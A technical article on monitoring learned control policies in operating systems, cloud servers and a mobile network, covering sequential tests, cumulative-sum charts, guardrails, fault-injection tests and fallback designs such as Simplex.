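The monitor declares a breach when the whole interval lies above the limit. The ordinary confidence interval already does at 50,000 calls, but it is reliable only if the monitor checks the data once. The confidence sequence lies entirely above the limit by 100,000 calls. If the district handles 40,000 calls an hour, the second check comes 75 minutes after the first.

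In a simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues with a 10% error rate, the chance that an ordinary interval had missed the true value at least once started at 10% and rose quickly, while the same chance for the confidence sequence never exceeded 10% in 10,000 observations. The confidence sequence formula is an approximation for large samples, so when events are rare, the monitor should count at least several dozen of them before using it.

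#### When observations are not independent

The formula also treats calls as independent, but a storm can make hundreds of them drop together. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)* (2023) simulated up to 20 measurements per user and applied a sequential test that treated them all as independent. The false alarm rate stayed at the intended 5% when a user's measurements were unrelated, but exceeded 5% when successive measurements had a correlation of 0.5.

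Averaging each user's measurements so far did not solve the problem. Those averages keep changing as new measurements arrive, so the quantity being tested changes during a standard sequential test. Spotify's safer option is to measure every user over the same fixed period and count the result once. For the mobile company, this could mean one figure per cell per night, compared with similar cells under the old rule. The monitor then can't declare a breach until the night is over.

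*Time-Uniform Dependent Central Limit Theory* (2026) extends confidence sequences to dependent data. Its guarantee is approximate and holds only once enough data have accumulated, so operators should test their monitor on old records.

### Regression detection at Netflix

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix put these ideas into practice. Netflix faced the same decision with software that was not a learned policy. During a canary release, it has to notice quickly if the new version of its app works worse than the old one.

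Netflix's engineers had often repeated tests designed to be run only once, so that they could find problems early. Lindon and colleagues simulated the effect with 100 comparisons between two identical groups, testing after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. At a nominal 5% error rate, two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 comparisons, while the sequential test raised none.

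Their test compares whole distributions, not just averages. One of Netflix's main indicators is the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. A new version could leave the average delay unchanged but make more viewers wait a very long time, and those viewers are the most likely to leave. For each delay, the test estimates the share of each version's videos that start within it. It draws a band of uncertainty around each version's curve and reports a difference if the bands don't overlap at some delay. Like a confidence sequence, the bands are valid each time the data are checked.

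In one release, the test took about 65 seconds to detect longer delays. By 100 seconds, the engineers could say that the median delay had risen by 11 to 255 milliseconds. In another release, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. The test detected the problem in 11.08 seconds by comparing the time between successful starts in the two groups. Lindon and colleagues estimate that Netflix's existing method would have taken at least 30 minutes in both cases.

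These are two selected successes at a company with an enormous number of events per second. A mobile operator should expect detection to take much longer, especially for rare events. By Lindon and colleagues' formula, with a 1% error rate and 10,000 observations per group, each band extends 3 percentage points on either side of its curve. This is adequate for download speeds or delays. But separating drop rates of 0.40% and 0.58% with these bands would take nearly 12 million calls per group, so a test built for rates or for the time between events is better for dropped calls.

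### The price in sensitivity

A test that stays valid at every look is less likely to detect real harm in a given amount of data. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* measured this reduction in power in a simulation with 500 observations per group and a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The table shows how often each method detected the difference. Confidence sequences belong to the always-valid family.

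| Method | 14 looks | A look after every observation |
|---|---|---|
| Group sequential test, correctly planned | 90–93% | Not practical |
| Always-valid tests | 67–72% | 71–77% |
| Ordinary test with the 5% divided by the number of looks | 75% | 40% |

Group sequential tests perform best when the amount of data collected matches the plan. When Spotify collected more data than planned, the tests' false-alarm rate rose from 5% to between 7% and 8%. When it collected less, the tests detected the difference only 71% to 83% of the time. Even simply dividing the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of looks worked well with 14 looks, but it is a poor choice for a monitor that checks the data hundreds of times.

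A group sequential test suits the mobile company's eight-week trial in one district because the trial has a fixed end and a predictable number of calls. An always-valid test suits a release that the company may decide to stop or continue at any time.

### Small lasting shifts

Neither kind of test is ideal for a policy that has already run well for months, because a long good record dilutes new harm. If 0.40% of calls drop each night for 30 nights and 0.58% drop each night after that, the average since the start doesn't pass 0.50% until 38 nights after the change. LaunchDarkly, which sells release-control software, notes the same effect in its product, where any late deterioration is weighed against all the earlier data from the rollout.

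A three-sigma chart uses only the latest reading and raises an alarm when that reading is more than three standard deviations from the baseline. The chart detects large jumps quickly, but a shift of one standard deviation rarely pushes a single reading that far.

The cumulative-sum chart lies between these extremes. It adds up small excesses over the baseline and forgets them when readings return to normal. To guard against a rise, the monitor first expresses each reading as y, the number of standard deviations above the baseline, and then updates a running sum C:

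Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + yₙ − k)

The sum starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting k at every step stops ordinary noise from building up, and taking the maximum with zero prevents a good month from offsetting later harm. Operators usually set k to half the shift they want to detect. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that this choice gives the shortest average delay in detecting that shift among all charts with the same average time between false alarms.

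*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook, gives an example with a baseline of 50, a standard deviation of 5, k = 0.5 and h = 5. The mean is about 1.3 standard deviations higher starting at the eighth reading, when the sum is 0.14.

| Reading | Value | y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
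| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The sum passes 5 at the twelfth reading, the fifth after the shift. A three-sigma chart raises an alarm only when a reading is above 65, and none of the 15 readings is that high.

The standard way to compare charts is by their average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. The textbook gives these figures for charts that watch for shifts in both directions:

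| Shift in standard deviations | Three-sigma chart | Cumulative sum | Cumulative sum with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

With one reading a night, the cumulative sum detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 nights, compared with 44 for the three-sigma chart, and raises fewer false alarms. The three-sigma chart is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, so many users run both, according to the textbook. The last column shows results when the sum starts at h/2 instead of zero, which suits the first nights after a repair, when another failure is more likely than usual.

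Adding rules about patterns, such as a long run of readings on one side of the baseline, also makes a three-sigma chart more sensitive. SigmaXL, a statistics software company, calculates that applying all eight common rules cuts the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 43.9 readings to about 9.7. But false alarms then come about every 88 readings instead of every 370. The cumulative sum detects the shift nearly as fast, with about a fifth as many false alarms.

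#### Fitting the chart to a margin

The standard chart detects a departure from the baseline, even one well within the margin. With a baseline of 0.40% and a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, a chart with k = 0.5 will eventually raise an alarm if the indicator stays at 0.45%, even though the operator has declared that level acceptable.

The solution is to subtract a larger amount. Setting k to half the shift puts the dividing line midway between the level to tolerate and the level to detect. If the company wants to tolerate 0.45% and detect 0.55%, the line is at the limit, 0.50%, and the sum tends to grow only when the true rate is above it. The threshold h has to change as well, and the company can use the old controller's records to check how often each candidate value would have caused a false alarm. The records are also useful because the published run lengths assume independent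 readings and a known baseline, which may not hold in practice.

### Many indicators at once

If an operator runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Whether to correct for this depends on how the operator combines the results.

#### Stop if any indicator shows harm

If any one indicator can trigger fallback, a single false alarm is enough to withdraw a good policy. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 20 indicators, each tested at 0.25%, the chance of at least one false alarm stays at or below 5%, even if the indicators are related. Testing repeatedly as new data arrive needs a separate correction, which a sequential test provides.

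The correction makes every test less sensitive, so adding trivial indicators to the list makes it harder to detect when important ones cross their limits. The division can be unequal, however. The mobile company could assign 2% to failed emergency calls and divide the remaining 3% among the other 19 indicators.

Spotify's *What is an Auto-Rollback?* suggests reducing false rollbacks by using different significance levels for different actions. Testing ten metrics at the 5% level produces about one false alarm in every two releases. A team could alert a person at the 5% level but require the 1% level for automatic rollback, which would reduce false rollbacks to about one in ten releases. Spotify also reserves automatic rollback for indicators such as crashes and errors, where an increase is always bad. It leaves decisions about revenue and user activity to people, because changes in these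 metrics are noisy or open to interpretation.

#### Continue only if every indicator is acceptable

The stricter rule extends the policy to more of the system only if every indicator passes a non-inferiority test. Schultzberg and colleagues show that this rule needs no correction to the error rate for the number of tests. If the policy has pushed dropped calls beyond their margin, it can pass only if the dropped-call test gives a wrong result, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Requiring the other 19 tests to pass as well cannot raise that chance.

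A harmless policy is likely to fail if it must pass every one of many tests. Here, a test's power is the chance that a harmless policy passes it. If ten independent tests each have the customary power of 80%, the chance that a harmless policy passes all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or less than 11%.

The correction therefore applies to the chance of failure. To keep it at 20% overall with ten indicators, Schultzberg and colleagues divide it by ten, so that each test has a 2% chance of failure and 98% power. If the tests are independent, all ten succeed 82% of the time. For a standard test with a 5% error rate, raising the power from 80% to 98% takes about 2.2 times as much data, so an eight-week trial would take nearly 18 weeks.

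Schultzberg and colleagues checked this with 100,000 simulated experiments per setting. Each experiment tested a good change using five metrics that should improve, five guardrails, and four further tests for deterioration and data quality. The target was to approve the change at least 80% of the time. When the metrics were independent, the decision rule approved it in 26% of experiments without any correction, 32% with only the error rates corrected, and 86% with the power corrected as well. When the metrics were almost perfectly correlated, the rule approved the change in 62% of experiments even without correction, because the tests tended to succeed or fail together.

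### When there is not enough data

If a monitor reports only "breach" or "no breach", then "no breach" can mean either that service is fine or that the monitor has too little data to tell. An interval estimate of the indicator separates these cases. If the interval lies entirely above the limit, there is a breach. If it lies entirely below, the indicator is acceptable, and if it contains the limit, the result is still undecided.

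Lindon and colleagues stop a test when they detect a difference or can rule out any difference larger than a tolerance the developer chooses. Without the second condition, a test of a harmless release could run forever.

Some cells produce data too slowly for a timely decision. In the rural cell with 40 calls a night and a drop rate of 0.40%, even an ordinary 95% interval needs about 15,300 calls to narrow to ±0.10 percentage points, which would take more than a year. The operator therefore has to set a deadline and decide in advance what happens if the result is still unclear by then.

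LaunchDarkly's software has used sequential tests since January 2026 and recalculates its results about every ten seconds. If a release ends with too few users on the new version to detect a deterioration, the software restores the old version, even if the customer has turned automatic rollback off. If the same unit of analysis, such as one customer account, has received both versions, the data are invalid and the software can't calculate a result, so it pauses the release at its current share until somebody intervenes.

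The default for a learned policy should depend on the stage and the harm. The next table gives one possible set of defaults for the mobile company.

| Result | Before extending the policy to another district | While the policy controls a district |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to be beyond the limit | Return to the old rule | Return to the old rule |
| Shown to be within the limit | Extend the policy | Continue |
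| Undecided before the deadline | Keep the present share and collect more data | Continue, but allow no new kinds of action |
| Undecided at the deadline | Do not extend | Return to the old rule and review the test |

Failed emergency calls are so rare that statistical proof could take years, which is too long to wait. The company can instead investigate every failed call and return the affected cells to the old rule until engineers know the cause.

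## Building the monitor and testing it with deliberate faults

Besides a statistical test for a breach, a monitor needs a way to run the test at the right times, supply it with measurements and act on the result. In their 2025 proposal for operating systems, Saxena and colleagues divide this work into a trigger that determines when to check, a rule that specifies what must hold, and an action to take when the rule is violated. A shared store keeps the measurements that the rules need.

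For the mobile company, the trigger could be a timer that fires every fifteen minutes. The rule would require that the confidence sequence for the dropped-call rate not lie entirely above 0.50%. If it did, the action would be to return the district to the old controller. The store would hold the night's counts of calls and drops.

### Guardrails for operating systems

The kernel, the core of an operating system, divides processor time, memory and storage among programs. Saxena and colleagues want kernel developers to declare rules for learned policies in a few lines of text. Software would then compile these rules into monitors inside the kernel.

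A timer or a function call can trigger a rule check. Timers suit rules about averages over a period, while function calls suit rules that must hold at every decision, such as never allocating more memory than is free. The rule and the trigger are separate, so a developer can check the same rule less often if checking adds too much overhead.

The store matters when a measurement comes from many places. One of the paper's examples is a rule that limits the average page fault delay to 2 milliseconds over every ten seconds. A page fault occurs when a program needs data that the system has not yet placed in its memory, and several parts of the kernel can cause one. Each part saves its measurements in the store, where the rule reads them.

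The proposal names six properties that a rule can check.

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs resemble the training data | The range and quartiles of each input match those in training |
| Similar inputs produce similar outputs | Noise in network measurements does not change the sending rate much |
| Outputs are legal | The policy allocates no more memory than exists |
| Decisions are good enough | A policy for keeping data in fast memory does better than random choice |
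| The policy is worth its cost | Computing a decision takes less time than the decision saves |
| The system stays fair and responsive | No task that is ready to run waits more than 100 milliseconds |

A policy's overhead is easy to overlook. Suppose every storage request needs a prediction that takes 5 microseconds, and the policy saves 100 microseconds on one request in 25. The average saving is 4 microseconds per request, so the model slows the system down even if every prediction is right. Decision quality also needs to be compared with a baseline. Dubeyko, in *Machine Learning (ML) library in Linux kernel*, proposes that a model should take over only when its advice works better than hand-written algorithms, though the code is still a proof of concept.

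When a rule fails, the monitor can take one of four actions:

- **Report** records the circumstances for engineers. It suits early warnings, such as inputs that are drifting away from the training data.
- **Replace** swaps the learned policy for a known safe one.
- **Retrain** starts new training on recent data. Training happens outside the kernel and takes time, so it doesn't stop harm that has already begun. The system also has to prevent a hostile program from triggering it over and over.
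- **Deprioritise** slows or ends other tasks to free resources. Saxena and colleagues consider this drastic and reserve it for cases where a fallback would not help.

For a breach of a guardrail metric, the mobile company would replace the policy at once and retrain it later.

#### The storage example

Saxena and colleagues demonstrate a guardrail on LinnOS, a learned model that predicts whether a solid-state disk will answer a request quickly or slowly. In a cluster that keeps copies of the data on several disks, the kernel withdraws a request that the model expects to be slow and sends it to another copy. A false submit is a request that the model expected to be fast but was slow.

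Once a second, the guardrail reads the share of false submits from the store. If it exceeds 5%, the guardrail sets a stored switch to "off" and the kernel returns to its default behaviour. LinnOS needs only small changes, according to slides by Saxena and colleagues. It has to check the switch before using a prediction and save its latest false-submit rate. In their test, the average storage delay after the guardrail triggered was lower than when LinnOS ran without one.

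A monitor that checks every second can still take longer than a second to detect a problem. Suppose the stored rate is an average over the past ten seconds, and a new workload raises false submits from 1% to 21%. The average rises by 2 percentage points a second, so it is exactly at the 5% threshold after two seconds and first exceeds it at the third check, when it reaches 7%.

The rule also covers only one of the model's two types of error. A broken model that predicted "slow" for every request would make no false submits, so the guardrail would leave it on while it redirected requests needlessly. A second rule on storage delay could detect this. The example also has no step that turns the model back on.

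#### Open problems and later work

Saxena and colleagues warn that correcting one violation can cause another, so that the system swings between the two. In a mobile network, one guardrail might wake cells when download speeds fall, while another puts cells to sleep when a site on battery power uses too much energy. On a busy night during a power cut, they could repeatedly wake the same cell and put it back to sleep. Ranking the guardrails and setting a minimum time between opposite actions would reduce this risk. Other open problems are keeping the monitors' computing overhead low, changing them without restarting the computer, and checking a rule only when the data behind it have changed.

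No full implementation of the 2025 proposal seems to have followed. The team's later article for ACM SIGOPS still lists monitors inside the kernel as a research direction and cites only that proposal. None of the four newest publications on the website of LDOS, the team's project, describes a full implementation.

*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) presents a related tool for computer security, a compiler that turns written security rules into monitors inside the Linux kernel, with a proof that each monitor matches its rule. The compiler separates events the kernel can block from events it can only observe, much as action limits differ from outcome limits. It rejects rules that the kernel could not enforce.

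### A working monitor in Linux

Linux already monitors replaceable schedulers, the learned or hand-written programs that choose each processor's next task. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class*, the kernel restores its default scheduler when it detects an error or a stalled task that is ready to run. An administrator can force the same switch with a key combination. The kernel also saves debugging information after an error and counts how often and for how long it has run in bypass mode, which it uses while loading or unloading a scheduler or recovering from a faulty one.

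In the source code, Heo and Vernet (2022) set the longest permitted timeout for a stalled task at 30 seconds. A patch by Heo includes an example scheduler that stalls tasks on command, so that developers can test the stall check. In the sample output, the kernel disables the scheduler after one task has failed to run for 6.478 seconds. The kernel also disables the scheduler when the stall check itself stops running, after the processor's regular timer detects that the check has not reported for 5.001 seconds.

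However, a stall check can miss severe harm. Sysman, Liargkovas and colleagues (2026), in *Polymorph*, ran a database alongside heavy batch work under several schedulers, none of them learned. The 99th-percentile delay, the time within which 99% of requests finish, was 17.9 milliseconds under the default scheduler, but 4,437 and 10,159 milliseconds under two replacements. In the 4,437-millisecond case, the database's processes waited behind 20-millisecond turns of batch work. They presumably still ran often enough to pass the stall check, but the database fell behind. A rule on request delay would have detected the problem.

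### SOL, a framework for learned agents

Microsoft's Azure cloud runs small management programs, called agents, on each server alongside customers' virtual machines. In *SOL*, Wang, Crankshaw and colleagues (2022) counted 77 agents and judged that 35% belonged to classes that could benefit from learning on the server itself. A learning agent adapts to whatever the customer is running, so nobody can fully test its model beforehand. It also runs at low priority, so the server may slow or suspend it when other work needs the processor.

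SOL splits each agent into two loops that run separately. The model loop collects data, learns and makes predictions. The actuator loop carries out actions, such as changing the processor's speed. It needs little computing time, so it can often still act when the model loop cannot.

Wang and colleagues built three agents with SOL. One of them, SmartOverclock, uses reinforcement learning to set a virtual machine's processor speed to 1.5, 1.9 or 2.3 gigahertz each second. Higher speeds use much more power but help only some programs. The agent has five safeguards.

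The agent discards any reading outside its possible range. For example, the number of instructions per second can't be negative or exceed the processor's maximum.

**Model assessment.** The agent compares the reward received at higher speeds with the expected reward at the normal speed. If the average difference over ten rounds is too low, SOL withholds the model's predictions and sends the actuator the normal speed as a default. The model keeps learning in the meantime, so it can recover.

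**Expiring predictions.** Every prediction has an expiry time. If the actuator has no valid prediction after waiting five seconds, it sets the normal speed.

**An end-to-end safeguard.** The actuator loop also checks whether a higher speed could help at all, regardless of what the model predicts. It calculates

α = (active cycles − stalled cycles) / all cycles

In a stalled cycle, the processor is active but waiting, for instance for data. If 700 of every 1,000 cycles are active and 600 of those are stalled, α is (700 − 600)/1,000 = 0.1, and a faster processor would do little to speed up the work. The agent takes the 90th percentile of α over the past 100 seconds and restores the normal speed if that value is below a threshold.

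A clean-up function stops the agent and returns the server to its normal state. Operations staff can call it at any time without knowing how the agent works, even if the agent has crashed or frozen. Calling it twice does no harm.

#### What happened when the researchers broke the agents

Wang and colleagues injected faults into all three agents on a test server. SmartHarvest lends a customer's idle processor cores to other work and must return them before the customer needs them. SmartMemory moves less-used data to slower, cheaper memory.

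| Agent | Fault or difficulty | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock | 5% of readings out of range | Performance fell 17% | No loss |
| SmartOverclock | Model always chose the highest speed | Power use rose 268% | Power use rose 18% |
| SmartOverclock | Model delayed for 30 seconds | Power use rose 36% | Power use rose 3% |
| SmartHarvest | Misleading readings | 99th-percentile delay rose by up to 40% | It rose by well under 10% |
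| SmartMemory | Rapidly changing workload | Target met 66% of the time | Target met 90% of the time |

The 268% increase came from a disk-limited program that gained nothing from a faster processor. The same broken model did no harm to a busy data store, because that program always benefits from higher speed. A test on the data store alone would have made the agent look safe without a model check.

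The researchers started the 30-second delay at the worst moment, just as the virtual machine finished a batch of work and became idle. A version of the agent that waited for its model kept the idle processor at high speed for the full 30 seconds, while SOL's actuator stopped waiting after five seconds.

SmartHarvest's misleading readings were all within the possible range. When a customer's machine uses all its cores, the agent's readings don't show whether the machine needed more. A model trained on these readings underestimates demand, so the data check discards them.

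SmartMemory's target was to serve at least 80% of memory accesses from fast memory. Its test workload ran for 150 seconds and then slept for 80, which made it hard to learn. Whenever the agent missed its target, the end-to-end safeguard moved the 100 most-used blocks of data back to fast memory. This corrected brief violations immediately, but it took minutes when the model was inaccurate for several rounds in a row. Adding the model assessment prevented that longer violation by blocking the bad predictions.

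These are good results, but Wang and colleagues mostly chose faults that SOL's safeguards were designed to handle, and they tested on a single server. They also don't report how often the safeguards triggered when nothing was wrong.

### Keeping the monitor independent of the policy

A fault in the policy should not disable the monitor. SOL's runtime shares a process with the agent, so a crash could stop the safeguards along with the model. Staff can still call the clean-up function from outside, but only after someone notices the crash. SmartOverclock's end-to-end check reads processor counters, as its model does, so a badly configured driver could corrupt both.

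Saxena and colleagues object that SOL ties each safeguard to a single agent. Several agents may affect the delay of memory accesses on a server, so a safeguard inside one of them is poorly placed to limit the total delay. They also argue that SOL leaves too much work to developers, who must write each performance check themselves.

*HELIOS* (2026) instead puts its limits in a separate layer between the policy and the system. The policy is a program, developed with a language model, that places services on cloud machines. The layer caps the share of services that can move in one step. With 200 services and a cap of 5%, for example, at most ten can move. If the policy crashes, the layer treats this as "no proposal", and the control loop still completes the step.

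*Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners* (2026) takes a similar approach to requests for machine-learning services. Its method reserves capacity for important requests, and the learned scheduler cannot give that capacity to others, however wrong its decisions are. But the guarantee depends on important requests being labelled correctly, and the guard cannot detect when another component mislabels one. Separating the monitor from the policy therefore isn't enough if the monitor relies on data that something else can corrupt.

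### When data are missing

A system should take a safe action if a prediction doesn't arrive in time, and how long it can wait depends on how quickly conditions change. SmartOverclock waits five seconds, because wasting power briefly does little harm. SmartHarvest waits only 100 milliseconds, because its customers may need their cores back immediately. SmartMemory leaves data where they are and relies on the end-to-end safeguard if their placement becomes a problem.

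The monitor's own measurements can also go missing. If LinnOS stopped updating its false-submit rate, the store would keep the last value, and any rule that passed on that value would keep passing. Every stored measurement therefore needs a timestamp and an expiry time. If the mobile company receives readings every 15 minutes, an expiry time of 35 minutes tolerates one lost reading but not two in a row.

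Missing data can also look like good data. If a cell fails completely and carries no calls, software that records its drop rate as 0% would make the district look better. The monitor should treat the rate as unknown and check why there were no calls.

### Checking the model or the outcome

SmartMemory did best with both a check on the model and a check on outcomes. The model check can prevent harm, but engineers have to design it for each model. The outcome check works for any policy and can also detect harm from broken equipment or an unexpected workload, but only after the harm has begun.

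The two kinds of check justify different actions. An inaccurate model doesn't always cause harm, as the data store example showed, so SOL at first just uses default predictions while the model continues to learn. An outcome that breaches its limit is harmful however accurate the model is, so SOL stops the agent's normal actions until the problem has passed.

### The cost of monitoring

A monitor uses some of the resources it is meant to protect. Wang and colleagues give the example of an Azure agent limited to 1% of processor time and 200 megabytes of memory. Detailed measurements can quickly use up much of that allowance. A virtual machine with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 4 million 4-kilobyte pages. Recording one bit per page takes about 0.5 megabytes, and doing so every 300 milliseconds produces 100 megabytes a minute. The scans can also slow the customer's programs.

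SmartMemory reduces this overhead by scanning most regions less often. To check that it isn't missing too much, it scans a random 10% of them at the full rate. If the slower scans would have missed more than 25% of the accesses in that sample, the agent stops relying on its model. An operator can use the same method elsewhere, with lightweight checks on the whole system and detailed ones on a random part of it.

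### An acceptance test

Whoever approves a monitor needs evidence that it works, and published accounts often lack it. *GenAI for Systems* (2026) reports that production memory systems combine learned components with rule-based checks, fixed fallbacks and monitoring. But *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (2025), a review of published cases, notes that one does not document its fallback and others do not establish how often the system failed or how well it recovered.

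#### The measures in DEPLOY-RL

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) defines measures that an operator can adapt. It tests a trained policy in simulation before deployment and does not monitor it at run time. After testing, it approves the policy, rejects it or abstains. If it abstains, a conventional controller takes over. Jang and colleagues tested DEPLOY-RL on simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant. The paper mill faults were sensor noise, delay and drift.

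Each simulated run receives a score:

f = 1 − (0.5v + 0.3c + 0.2r)

Here v is the rate of violations, c measures how bad the worst cases are, and r is the recovery time as a share of the run. A run fails if it scores below 0.8. With v = 0.10, c = 0.30 and r = 0.25, the score is 0.81 and the run passes. If recovery takes 35% of the run instead, the score falls to 0.79 and the run fails. Like other combined scores, this one can hide a problem. A run with a 20% violation rate (v = 0.20), c = 0.20 and immediate recovery scores 0.84 and passes.

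The gate estimates the probability that a policy will fail and adds an allowance for error, which it calculates from 500 other policies with known results. It approves the policy if the sum is at most 5%, rejects it if the estimate alone is above 5%, and otherwise abstains. With an allowance of 2 percentage points, it would approve a policy with an estimate of 2%, abstain at 4% and reject at 7%.

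| Measure | Meaning in DEPLOY-RL | Result | Equivalent for a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-go rate | Share of approved policies that fail | 4.4% | Share of harmful faults that it misses |
| Coverage | Share of policies that receive a definite decision | 88.6% | Share of tests with a clear result before the deadline |
| Recovery time | Time to return to acceptable operation | 15% shorter than with the comparison gate | Time from the start of a fault until service is back within its limits |
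| Certification cost | Simulated runs used to search for failures | 152 | Number of test runs |
| Fallback burden | Share of runs that trigger the fallback | 11.4% | Share of time spent in fallback |

The comparison gate, which relied on disagreement among several neural networks, had a false-go rate of 8.6% and coverage of 79.8%. Removing DEPLOY-RL's option to abstain raised its false-go rate to 16.4%.

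The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the measured result. It ensures that at most 10% of *all* assessed policies are both approved and unsafe, so if the gate approved only half of the policies, up to a fifth of the approved ones could be unsafe. The guarantee also assumes that the simulated conditions match the real ones. When they differed by 10%, the false-go rate rose from 4.4% to 7.2%, and when they differed by 30%, it reached 19.4%. Repeatedly recalibrating the gate reduced the rate at 30% to 9.2%.

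#### Faults to inject

The next table gives a possible set of tests for the mobile company's monitor.

| Condition | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Normal nights with no fault | No breach |
| Dropped calls rise to 0.45% | No breach, because the rate is within the margin |
| Dropped calls rise to 0.70% | Breach within the agreed time |
| 5% of load readings are out of range | Discard them and continue |
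| A load counter sticks at 3% | Alarm, because the load doesn't match the number of calls |
| All readings stop | Return to the old controller when the last reading expires |
| The policy tries to put every cell to sleep | Block the command |
| The policy crashes | Return to the old controller and keep monitoring |
| The monitor stops | A separate timer returns the district to the old controller |

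Many of these tests don't need to affect customers. To simulate more dropped calls, engineers can take recordings of normal nights and relabel a random 0.3% of the successful calls as dropped, which raises the drop rate from 0.40% to about 0.70%. Real failures often come in bursts, so some recordings should have the extra drops concentrated in a few cells or minutes. Engineers need a test network or a simulator to test crashes and lost readings, because replaying recordings doesn't show whether the fallback takes over.

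The engineers should repeat each fault in busy and quiet districts and at the worst moment they can think of, as Wang and colleagues did with the delayed model. They should also combine faults, for instance by stopping the readings just after the policy has put several cells to sleep. Someone other than the monitor's developers should choose some of the faults, because developers tend to test for failures they have thought of.

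#### Figures to demand

The company could set these requirements before the test begins.

| Figure | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Fewer than one in 100 nights | No alarm in 299 normal nights |
| Missed breaches | Fewer than 5% of faults that raise dropped calls to 0.70% | No miss in 59 different test nights |
| Detection delay | Under 90 minutes in 95% of those tests | Time from the first extra dropped call to the breach |
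| Time in fallback | Less than 3% of normal nights | Total time under the old controller, including checks after false alarms |

The requirement determines the number of test nights. If a monitor missed 5% of breaches, the chance of detecting 59 in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. After 59 successes, the company can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 5%. Allowing one miss requires 93 nights. The nights have to be different, because replaying the same recording 59 times provides little more evidence than playing it once.

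The limit on detection delay must be set for a specific size of fault. In the earlier example with a rate of 0.58%, the monitor took two and a half hours to detect the change, so a 90-minute limit would be too strict for a change that small.

Time in fallback measures what the monitor costs. If the policy saves $600 a night and spends 11.4% of nights in fallback, as in DEPLOY-RL's simulations, the company loses an average of $68 a night in savings. A high figure can also mean that the policy often proposes unsafe actions. *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (2026) uses the fallback rate to compare schedulers in this way. Its own learned scheduler rarely needed the fallback and met 99.8% of its strict deadlines without one. But at 200 such deadlines a second, it would still miss one every 2.5 seconds on average, so a low fallback rate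 does not justify removing the fallback.

A low intervention rate doesn't prove that a monitor works, because a monitor that misses every breach never intervenes. *LabGuard* (2026) reports intervention rates of at most 0.5% for monitors on learned controllers for simulated laboratory robots. In most of the tests, however, the safety layer that contained the monitors also counted the violations, and only the pouring experiment had an independent check. In the mobile company's test, the engineers know when each fault began and how many calls it affected, so they can judge the monitor without relying on its log.

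## Handing control to the fallback

Detecting a breach prevents harm only if a fallback can take over in time. Before the policy starts, the operator has to choose the fallback, calculate how early it must take over, and test it in the conditions the policy may leave behind.

### What can take over

| Fallback | Example for the mobile company | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Old controller | The hand-written rule for sleeping cells | Working software, up-to-date settings and live measurements |
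| Neutral state | Every cell on | A state in which the system can safely remain |
| Narrower range of action | The policy may wake cells but not put more to sleep | Remaining actions that do little harm even if the policy is wrong |
| Human | The engineer on duty | Enough time, information and practice |

The old controller usually has the longest record, but it stays reliable only while somebody maintains it. A neutral state is simpler because it needs no further decisions. SOL's agent for processor speed, for example, returns to the normal speed. But many systems have no neutral state. Switching off a cooling plant overheats the servers, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) calls a system fail-safe if a fault in it causes no damage. For other systems it provides a safety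 controller, which has to keep making decisions after the fault.

Narrowing the policy's range preserves some of the savings and suits an early warning. It is no help if the policy's software has crashed.

A human can handle situations that nobody planned for, but often not quickly enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to recover. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. That system wasn't learned, and it was backing up a person rather than a policy, but a human backing up a policy would have had the same few seconds to act. A duty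 engineer is therefore a realistic fallback only for harm that develops over hours.

### The Simplex architecture

Sha and colleagues developed Simplex at Carnegie Mellon University for factories and defence systems whose owners were afraid to upgrade them. In one of their examples, researchers had improved a production process, but the line manager refused to install the change because the last edit to the control code had stopped the plant.

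Simplex pairs a high-performance controller that is too complex for engineers to verify with a simple, trusted one. A switch monitors the plant and gives control to the trusted controller when necessary. Sha and colleagues define the switch's rules in terms of inputs, outputs and the state of the plant, without reference to a controller's internal workings, so the design also works for a neural network, although they had ordinary software in mind.

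The plant's states fall into three classes. Mishap states involve damage or injury, operational states are those the plant needs for its work, and hazardous states are everything in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state.

In one prototype, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod standing on its end. Audience members could insert any bug into the control software while it ran. Sha and colleagues report that changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

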